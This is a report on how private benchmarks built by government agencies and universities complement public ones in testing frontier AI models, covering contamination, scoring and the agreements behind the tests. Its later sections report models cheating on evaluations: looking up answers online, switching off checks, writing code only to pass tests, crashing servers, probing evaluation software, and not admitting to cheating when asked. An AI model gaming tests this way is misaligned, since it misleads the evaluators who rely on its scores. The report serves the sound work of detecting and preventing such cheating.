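# Private benchmarks built with universities and government agencies, and how they complement public benchmarks in testing frontier AI models

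## What public and private benchmarks are, and who builds them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare AI models. A simple item from competition mathematics might be to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 1,000. The correct answer is 1. A model earns one point for that answer and none for any other, regardless of its working. OTIS-AIME 2025, a benchmark of this type, contains 30 problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly.

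Items can also be long tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 489 problems from popular open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives the project's code and a bug report, edits the code, and gets credit for the test cases that the edited code passes.

A model's score also depends on the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and budget an evaluator uses to run the model. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI models, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics items. Without that prompt, the model scored 5 to 10% lower on the same items (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

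CAISI mostly uses its benchmarks to measure frontier models. By "frontier" it means the most capable models that developers have released by a given date, so an unchanged model can fall behind as better ones are released. GPT-5 was among the leading US models in September 2025. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, performed about as well as GPT-5, so it placed the Chinese model roughly eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also tracks the US and Chinese frontiers separately, so it can describe a model as leading in China but lagging overall.

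### Degrees of access

Anyone can obtain the items in a public benchmark, including the developers of the models being tested. GPQA, developed by researchers at New York University, is a standard example. PhD-level experts wrote its multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. CAISI runs the Diamond subset, which keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

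A semi-private benchmark has unpublished items that a few outside parties may have seen. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains a semi-private set for ARC-AGI-2, its test of abstract reasoning. CAISI uses "semi-private" here to mean that the tasks "may have been exposed to limited third-parties".

The builder of a private benchmark withholds its items from the public and from model developers. CAISI's main example in software engineering is PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language and hidden test cases check the result. PortBench's existence and type of task are public knowledge, and only the items are secret. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI labels PortBench "non-public" and another of its tests, HijackEval, "private", apparently with the same meaning.

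Some testing is more restricted. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI will test their models in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. This seems slightly at odds with the centre's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which lists leading "unclassified evaluations" among the centre's duties. The page also lists the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies as partners, and they probably share the classified work. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, also runs a separate testing programme called AITE, and in its road map NIST plans enough data security to handle government information that is controlled but unclassified.

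A classified environment restricts who may watch the test and read the results. The model may still have seen the questions in training, since an evaluator could run a public benchmark such as GPQA there.

### Unpublished, held-out and uncontaminated

"Unpublished", "held-out" and "uncontaminated" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An unpublished test item is one that nobody has released. An item is held-out for a particular model if the developer did not use it to train or tune that model. "Uncontaminated" is the strongest of the three terms, and means that neither the item nor its solution is in the model's training data or accessible to the model during the test.

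These properties do not always occur together. A mathematics contest that appears in print after a model has finished training is published but still held-out for that model, though perhaps not for its successor. An unpublished item is no longer held-out if a developer sees it during a test session and later trains on it. An item can also stay unpublished while its solution circulates. If a programmer had already ported one of the PortBench tools and posted the code, a model could have learned from that code even if CAISI had released nothing.

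Contamination can also happen during a test, when a model looks up answers, and keeping items out of training doesn't prevent this. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, searched the centre's own test logs for cheating. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, models had used their tools to look up walkthroughs and answers on the internet. On SWE-bench Verified, models had looked up newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. These lookups produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and at least 0.1% of the SWE-bench logs.

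In its DeepSeek V4 evaluation, CAISI describes both PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set as "held-out and uncontaminated". For PortBench, this description relies on CAISI's control of the items. For the ARC-AGI-2 set, it also relies on confidence that any third parties who saw the tasks did not train on them, because CAISI's definition of "semi-private" allows for such exposure. An outsider can check that a set is unpublished, but confirming that it was held out of training requires access to the training data, which usually only the developer has.

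### Who builds them

Universities, AI companies, foundations and governments all build benchmarks, and the type of builder does not reliably indicate how open a benchmark is. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI developed SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience, which are also public, so its tests help to rank its competitors. CAISI keeps PortBench private but describes its CTF-Archive benchmark as public. It assembled CTF-Archive from 285 security challenges on an Arizona State University platform.

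Private tests also exist outside the US government. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential testing, reports tests of a Google model on a private benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. It also reports a test, in partnership with Singapore's AI safety institute, on a private set of prompts about harmful content in that country. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) works directly with CAISI, and the two used "a small set of public and private benchmarks" for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

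CAISI began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an executive order from President Trump that renames AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) reported on the order's effects inside NASA in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. The assessments of Chinese models carry the name CAISI.

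The centre's mandate to test those models comes from America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration released in July 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the plan directs CAISI to research frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI must also assess the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and the security weaknesses and foreign influence that might come with an adversary's models. It is now also responsible for ensuring US dominance of international standards, so it has a national interest in the results of its evaluations.

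CAISI works with American developers through voluntary agreements. It needs no one's consent to test an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own cloud servers. It accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, and for the capability tests it used versions with system-level safeguards switched off. The public cannot get those versions, so these tests depend on the companies' cooperation.

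Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell between the two cases. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted at the time. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single public benchmark, the 41-task ExploitBench, and the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models.

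### The September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* called it the first comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek against US frontier models by a government agency. Later evaluations followed the same pattern, including the mix of public and private tests.

CAISI compared seven models on 19 benchmarks. Three of the models came from DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four from US companies (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance. The other six presumably covered agent hijacking, jailbreaking and political censorship, on which CAISI also reported results.

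In the release, NIST describes the tests as a combination of public benchmarks and "private benchmarks built by CAISI in partnership with academic institutions and other federal agencies", but it does not say how many of the 19 were private, which ones they were, or which universities and agencies helped with each.

Later CAISI publications supply part of the list. Together, the DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 assessments refer readers to the full 2025 report for descriptions of eleven benchmarks. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, gave scores for eight of them. The scores for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified match the figures from the September evaluation reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

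| Benchmark | Domain | Status in later CAISI publications | GPT-5 (%) | DeepSeek V3.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Cyber | No label | 73.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | "Internal" | 65.6 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Public, from OpenAI | 63.0 | 54.8 |
| Breakpoint | Software | No label | n/a | n/a |
| GPQA | Science | Public, from New York University | 86.9 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | No label | 89.8 | 89.0 |
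| MMMLU | Knowledge | No label | 87.7 | 82.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Knowledge | No label | n/a | n/a |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public, built by CAISI | 91.8 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public, built by CAISI | 91.9 | 77.6 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public, built by CAISI | n/a | n/a |

If all eleven belong to the thirteen performance tests, two remain unidentified. CVE-Bench is the best candidate for a private one, because Hamin and Edelman mark it "Internal". But university researchers have published a cybersecurity benchmark under the same name, so "Internal" could mean either a private set of items or just CAISI's own version of the public one. The three mathematics sets are also candidates. CAISI built them from contest questions; SMT 2025, for example, uses questions from the Stanford Math Tournament. CAISI called the sets public in July 2026, but they may have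 been private in September 2025 and released later.

GPT-5 led DeepSeek V3.1 by 33.5 points on Cybench and 28.9 on CVE-Bench, but by less than one point on MMLU-Pro. The Cybench gap is the largest in the table, even though the test's answers are on the open internet. The 2025 results are therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek did worse on private tests because they were private. The kind of task explains at least as much, since the models were close on most of the question-and-answer sets and far apart on cyber tasks that require many steps with tools.

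Builders of private tests say they want to avoid contamination and cover what existing tests miss. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, argued in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that evaluators can trust a result more when the model has never seen the data. NIST has designed AITE on the same principle, using test data that models have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Scale also cites coverage as a reason for DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it built with the centre. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's researchers wanted to study how models handle realistic questions whose purpose could be good or bad, because existing benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests.

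## How published test questions inflate scores

A model overfits a benchmark when it scores higher than its ability on similar tasks would justify. Publishing the questions makes this possible in several ways. Copies of the questions, reworded versions and worked solutions can all end up in the training data. Developers can generate practice tasks that imitate the benchmark, or build several versions of a model and release whichever scores best. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser) can also find the answers online during the test.

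Developers usually try to prevent this through decontamination, which means searching the training data for text that matches benchmark items and deleting it. This mainly removes exact copies, so published questions can still inflate scores in other ways.

### Copies of the items

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where people often repost benchmark items. A model trained on several copies of a question and its answer may be able to produce the answer without solving the problem.

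*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by deliberately training a model on benchmark questions. One version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, was trained on 15,000 ordinary reasoning examples, and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of every item in six benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean one. Its score was higher on one mathematics contest, AIME 2025 (40.0% against 21.7%), but the same on another, AMC 2023. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, but it used nearly ninety times as much data as the contaminated version.

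Copies of test questions also get into training data by accident. Olmo 3 is unusual among language models because its developers publish its training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched that data and found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the training sets. The copies were there even though the Olmo team had decontaminated its data, and the team had reported ZebraLogic scores for the model. It has since fixed the error. Deleting exact copies would prevent this problem only if developers found them all.

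The classic measurement of this inflation in released models, now mostly of historical interest, used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a comparable set of 1,205 new problems, without help from language models. They matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, human solvers finished an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

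The largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8%. Phi and Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the overfit models had some real skill, since Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspected that strong models learn arithmetic well enough for leaked items to make no difference, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting and the company was unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

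### Rewordings and worked solutions

Training data can give away the answer to a test question without containing the question's text. One exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data includes a different function that does the same thing. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a training example a semantic duplicate, because a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test question.

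They found these duplicates by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They compared benchmark items with a 1% sample of Olmo 3's early training data and all of its later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A language model then judged whether the closest matches were duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

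They also ran published decontamination methods, including those used for GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, on the confirmed duplicates. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the methods removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

Flattening a list is such a common task that any large collection of code will include a solution, and human programmers also learn it from examples, so the MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. It would be more useful to measure how much duplicates raise scores on a benchmark whose problems would otherwise be new to the model.

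Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles that had no duplicates in the Olmo data they searched. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with four variants of each item in half of MuSR. After ten passes through the data, models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained on clean data.

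The experimenters estimated that rate of four duplicates per item from MBPP. But they duplicated 125 items at once, so MuSR puzzles made up 5% of the training examples, probably far more than a single benchmark's share in normal training. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap arose because the clean model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The direction of the effect is credible because two Qwen models showed it too, but its size could be quite different in commercial models.

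SWE-bench Verified tests models on bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the corrected code and the release notes are public. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each item. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details that a model could know only from training. All three models could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem statement for at least some items. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the item's identification number. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

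The audit also found that many problems had faulty tests. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected correct fixes. In 18.8%, they checked for features the problem description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other faults.

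Faulty tests lower the scores of models that have never seen the solution and favour those that have. In one item, the hidden tests required a specific parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning referred to the software release that introduced the parameter. About 82 of the 500 items are faulty. If a model with no prior exposure failed all 82, it could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

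Models can memorise a patch and still fail the question. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks, describes some that misjudged where the bug was and so failed to apply the patch in the right place. Even so, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found less contamination. It has since audited that benchmark too, and noted that frontier models' pass rate on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

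Deleting copies of the SWE-bench items from the training data would not solve this, because the fixes would still be in the projects' own code. AI developers have good reason to train on that code, since it is some of the best open-source software available.

GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, but both models may have seen some of the fixes in training. OpenAI's audit didn't include any Chinese models, so it can't show which of the two gained more from that.

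### Practice tasks modelled on a benchmark

Developers now use language models to write large amounts of training material. They can change the names, numbers or story in a benchmark item, or imitate the format of the whole test. Removing the original items from the training data (decontamination) offers little protection, because hundreds of close imitations can remain.

The effect depends heavily on the benchmark. In separate experiments, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or generated variants of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on the original items from both halves.

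| Benchmark | Score before (%) | After exact copies: trained half / other half (%) | After variants: trained half / other half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning puzzles) | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.8 / 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

Training on variants of MuSR questions raised the score about as much as training on exact copies, and the gain was just as large on questions the model had not trained on. On ZebraLogic, training on paraphrases barely changed the score, and training on more heavily rewritten questions lowered it by more than 8 points. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because about half of the benchmark was already in the model's training data.

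Such gains are inflation only if the model has not improved at the wider skill. On MBPP, training on variants also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model had apparently learned something useful about programming. After the MuSR training, scores on a related set of detective puzzles did not change. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves across one benchmark but not on similar ones. However, Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the detective puzzles both before and after training, so they were poorly suited to detecting improvement.

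### Choosing a version by its score

Developers usually train several versions of a model and choose one to release. If they choose the one with the highest benchmark score, that score will partly reflect luck on those particular questions.

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that can each solve 80% of problems like those in the 30-item OTIS-AIME. The standard deviation of one version's score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 points. If the ten scores are independent, the highest will average around 90%, so reporting it would overstate the model's ability by about 10 points. With 500 items, reporting the highest score would overstate it by less than 3 points. Real versions of a model tend to succeed and fail on the same items, which makes the overstatement smaller.

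Zhang and colleagues suggested this kind of selection and training data that resembled the benchmark as possible causes of the drops on GSM1k, but they did not measure either. They found that several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems, which either selection by score or contamination could explain. Removing copies of the test from the training data does not prevent selection, because the developer only needs to run the test and see the score.

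### Looking up the answer during the test

Cleaning the training data cannot stop an agent from looking up answers, even to questions newer than the model. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's logs and found both such lookups and grader gaming, in which a model satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing the intended task. CAISI reports the successful cases by model, and Hamin and Edelman's rates are lower bounds.

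| Benchmark | What the models did | Models that succeeded | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | GPT-5 (three times), o3 (once) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | o3 (twice) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks or wrote code only to satisfy the tests | o4-mini (five times) | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench | Crashed the target server without using the intended flaw | Several, including Opus 4, o3 and GPT-4o | 4.8% |

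These rates are averages over many models, so the effect on one model's score can be larger. The five cases from o4-mini came from a single run of 498 tasks, so they account for one percentage point of that model's score. GPT-5's three lookups on Cybench could have added at most 7.5 points, assuming one attempt at each of the 40 tasks. That is too little to account for its 33.5-point lead over DeepSeek V3.1, unless CAISI's search missed many more lookups.

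The highest rate was on CAISI's unpublished version of CVE-Bench, which combines some of the public tasks with extra private ones. This explains the label "Internal", whose meaning the previous section left open. Several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks. Keeping tasks private does not prevent this, because a model can exploit a weak scoring program without having seen the task before.

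CAISI counts a shortcut as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the test, even if the instructions don't forbid it. Its Cybench instructions previously did not forbid models from looking up answers. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre has since rewritten its rules and now runs coding tests offline. Its cyber tests allow models to install software and visit approved sites.

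Agents look up answers more often when their main job is searching the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open research agent, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions, and it got about 95% of those right. Excluding those questions lowers its score from 87% to about 85%.

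Wang and colleagues report that search-time contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on medical and related questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That seems too high for the effect of leaked answers alone. The figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions where the search results showed no trace of the benchmark, 20.8%. But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, and leaving those out lowers its overall score by 1.5 points, to 23.3%. The rest of the 4-point gap may just mean that some questions were easier than others.

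A model can also find many of the answers online without its score rising much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. CAISI's *Background* cites a larger effect found by Scale AI, where performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks. That figure probably applies only to questions whose answers were on the site.

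More recent models still try to cheat. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on cybersecurity tasks did so, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of cases, The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported. Some models searched for solutions online, and others attacked systems outside the task or probed the evaluation software. This rate counts attempts, so it can't be compared with CAISI's rates, which count successes. AISI reviews its transcripts by hand and believes no undetected cheating has affected its published results.

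### How evaluators detect contamination

The simplest method is overlap search, in which an evaluator searches the training data for long runs of text that match the test, such as 13 consecutive words or 50 consecutive characters. This takes little computation and finds exact copies, but it misses most rewordings. Searching with embeddings finds more rewordings but takes more computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight high-end processors to cover a small part of one model's training data. Their language-model judge also missed 30% of the CodeForces matches in which human reviewers considered the test problem a special case of the training example. Both kinds of search require access to the training data.

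Evaluators without that access can test the model's memory by giving it the first part of an item and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. OpenAI questioned the three models in a similar way but more persistently, and a second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answers away. A model that recites a long and unusual passage has almost certainly seen it, but a model may have learned from an item, or from a reworded version of it, even if it recites nothing.

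A related method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to text. For a text with c characters, Zhang and colleagues calculated

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where each term is the log of the probability that the model gives to the next piece of text after seeing everything before it. A high value suggests that the text is familiar. Models with higher values on GSM8K tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (the paper's summary gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would mean a stronger relationship).

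Some models were exceptions. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral-8x22b had the lowest and highest values of all the models, yet overfit by similar amounts. Math-Shepherd, a mathematics model, overfit badly despite a fairly low value. Zhang and colleagues suspected that its synthetic training data had exposed it to the reasoning for GSM8K problems without including the problems themselves.

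Lookups during a test leave evidence in the logs. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes having several language models read each log along with the intended solution and a list of known forms of cheating. Each model rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked the cases where the cheating succeeded. The method can miss unfamiliar forms of cheating, and it needs complete logs, which many commercial agents don't provide. Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

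The remaining method is to compare a model's scores on old and fresh items, as GSM1k did. Researchers had reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on public mathematics tests even when training rewarded random or incorrect answers. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) attributes these results to contamination and, for an uncontaminated comparison, tests models on new arithmetic problems generated by a program. This method works without access to training data, but a lower score on fresh items can have other causes, such as greater difficulty.

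Newly written questions can also fail to reveal inflation. In the MuSR experiment, training on variants of half the items raised scores just as much on the other half, which the model had not trained on. A new test built like MuSR would probably have shown no drop, and an evaluator would have concluded that the model's original score was not inflated. Detecting this kind of inflation requires a test of the same skill in a different format, on which the model scores well above chance.

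## How agencies build tests with universities and contractors

Building a new test takes subject experts, software engineers and enough computing power to run the models, and few government agencies have all of these for every subject they want to cover. Agencies share the work with outsiders in different ways. For CTF-Archive, CAISI used challenges that Arizona State University had already collected, but it built PortBench itself. Scale AI developed DualChem under an agreement with CAISI and unveiled it in October 2026. In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, outside experts can submit a dataset that NIST keeps and runs.

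### From the choice of subject to the first use

The agency usually has the most say over the subject. The government chose chemistry for DualChem after Scale AI asked which areas of national security to start with, according to FedScoop. Scale had suggested mathematics, reasoning and AI coding as possible subjects when it announced the partnership in February 2025. The change makes sense because a company can write mathematics questions without the government's help, but officials know more about which chemical knowledge is dangerous. In AITE, outside experts propose tasks and NIST chooses among them. NIST (2026) says in its road map that it will at first favour tests that are easy to add and likely to have an impact.

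The next step is to write or collect the items. One example is AITE's genome test, for which NIST has published the specification. Laboratories read a person's DNA in pieces, and software compares the pieces with a reference genome and lists the differences, called variants. The software makes mistakes, so specialists check its lists against images of the data. In the test, a model sees one of these images and a list of supposed variants, and must decide whether the whole list is correct. NIST made 10,000 items in April 2026. Most of the genome contains no variants, so NIST chose regions where variants are difficult to identify.

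Experts then check the answers. For the genome test, NIST took the correct answers from a reconstruction of the DNA that combined several sequencing technologies. Experts confirmed these answers, and one also spot-checked the finished data. Written questions usually need more review, because a question can have two defensible answers. At least two experts from different organisations checked the 408 multiple-choice questions in WMDP-Chem, a public chemistry benchmark, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

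*ChemExplain*, another chemistry benchmark, shows why one reviewer is not enough. Eight chemists answered 600 of its questions without seeing the research papers behind them. On average they got 73.3% right, so a single chemist would have disagreed with the official answer on about a quarter of the questions. When the eight chemists' answers were counted as votes, however, the official answer received the most votes on 99.7% of the questions (*ChemExplain*, 2026). If a wrong option were also a valid answer, the chemists who missed the official answer should have tended to agree on it. But on 77.5% of the 414 questions that two or three chemists got wrong, they chose different wrong options.

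The builder also needs a scoring rule that a computer can apply. Even multiple-choice questions involve a decision here. The Beam evaluators did not let the model write out an answer to the WMDP-Chem questions. They compared the probabilities that it gave to the four letters and took the highest:

answer = argmax log p(y | question), for y in {A, B, C, D}.

This avoids misreading a long reply, but it gives the model no chance to reason before answering. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

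For the genome test, NIST (2026) averages two error rates:

C = (P_miss + P_false alarm) / 2.

P_miss is how often the model accepts a list that contains an error, and P_false alarm is how often it rejects a correct list. A perfect model scores 0. A model that accepts every list misses all the errors but raises no false alarms, so it scores 0.5. A model that flips a coin also scores 0.5 on average.

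NIST tried the test on one unnamed open model, which scored 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.57 (NIST's *AITE Test Results*). Lower scores are better, so this is worse than flipping a coin, and with 10,000 items it is very unlikely to be bad luck. Some feature of the images may mislead the model, or there may be a fault in the prompt or the answers. The specification doesn't mention a human baseline, meaning people's score on the same items, which would help to settle this. If specialists in reading these images scored close to 0, the items would probably be sound.

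Human baselines are expensive, especially in studies of how much a model helps people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study published by Scale, people without biology training worked for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, some with language models and some without. Many benchmark builders only compare models with each other, which costs far less but cannot show how a model compares with a person.

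Evaluators use trial runs to check their own set-up as well as the questions. Before reporting GLM-5.2's scores, CAISI reproduced the results Z.ai had published for GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics contest. If CAISI had configured the model wrongly, its scores would probably have been lower than Z.ai's. CAISI can't make this check with PortBench, because developers can't run it. Evaluators therefore need public benchmarks partly to be confident that they are running the private ones properly.

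### The agreements behind a test

The usual contract for joint work is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Under US law, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it can't pay the partner. The law also lets the laboratory withhold commercially sensitive results from public-records requests for up to five years, which is longer than most AI benchmarks stay useful.

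Scale's partnership with the centre is a CRADA, so Scale presumably paid for its own work on DualChem. NIST also requires a CRADA from members of its AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations that contribute expertise, data, products or models. Having a CRADA therefore doesn't show that an organisation has built a test, since many may have signed one only to join the consortium.

A memorandum of understanding is looser and records what two parties intend to do, usually without creating legally enforceable duties. In August 2024 the centre signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI calls its May 2026 arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "agreements", and says they build on earlier partnerships that it has renegotiated. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations with developers,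 including some of unreleased models. These agreements give CAISI models to test but not the test questions, which have to come from elsewhere.

Some of the questions may come from other agencies. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the government. Through it, agency staff can take part in CAISI's evaluations and give feedback. Other agencies helped with the private benchmarks in CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, probably through the taskforce.

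NIST also uses narrower contracts for material that someone else owns. Its standard agreement for ARIA, an earlier programme that tests AI systems submitted by outsiders, covers the transfer of software, access credentials and AI-generated data for research (NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*). AITE has its own participation agreement.

An agency may need no agreement at all if a university has already published its work.

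### CTF-Archive and the university's collection

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a secret string of text, called the flag. A computer can score an attempt by checking the submitted string. The competitions typically last only 24 to 48 hours, and the organisers often shut down the servers afterwards, so anyone who wants to try a challenge later has to rebuild it by hand. *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani and colleagues, 2025) preserves old challenges in working form on pwn.college, Arizona State University's teaching platform, for students there and elsewhere.

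This saved CAISI much of the work, because the competition organisers had already written the challenges and flags, and the university had kept them running. CAISI selected 285 difficult challenges for a benchmark, which it calls CTF-Archive-Diamond in its DeepSeek V4 evaluation. The score is the percentage of challenges a model completes. CAISI says that it drew the challenges from the platform but mentions no joint work with the university. CTF-Archive is therefore a weak example of partnership, since a private company could have done the same.

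The disadvantage is that the material is also available to models. The archive is open source, and pwn.college's *CTF Archive* page links to a public copy of its files. Competitors often post their solutions, as they did for Cybench, another set of old CTF challenges. Researchers have used challenges from the archive to build a training environment for AI agents, so a model could have been trained on some of the items CAISI uses.

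CAISI did not label the benchmark public or private in May 2026, then labeled it public in July. The label could mean that CAISI has released its own selection and scoring code, or only that the original challenges are public. The difference matters little for contamination, because a developer that trained a model on the whole archive would have included CAISI's 285 challenges even without knowing which they were.

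### PortBench and the hidden test cases

PortBench needed no outside collection. Each item is a command-line tool, a program that people run by typing commands, and the model rewrites the tool from its source code.

For a tool that counts the words in a file, a hidden test case might run the original and the new version on the same file and pass the new version if the counts match. The original program supplies the right answers, so the builder doesn't need an expert to write each one. The test also checks what the program does without examining how the model wrote it. If CAISI built its tests this way, PortBench should largely avoid the overly specific tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

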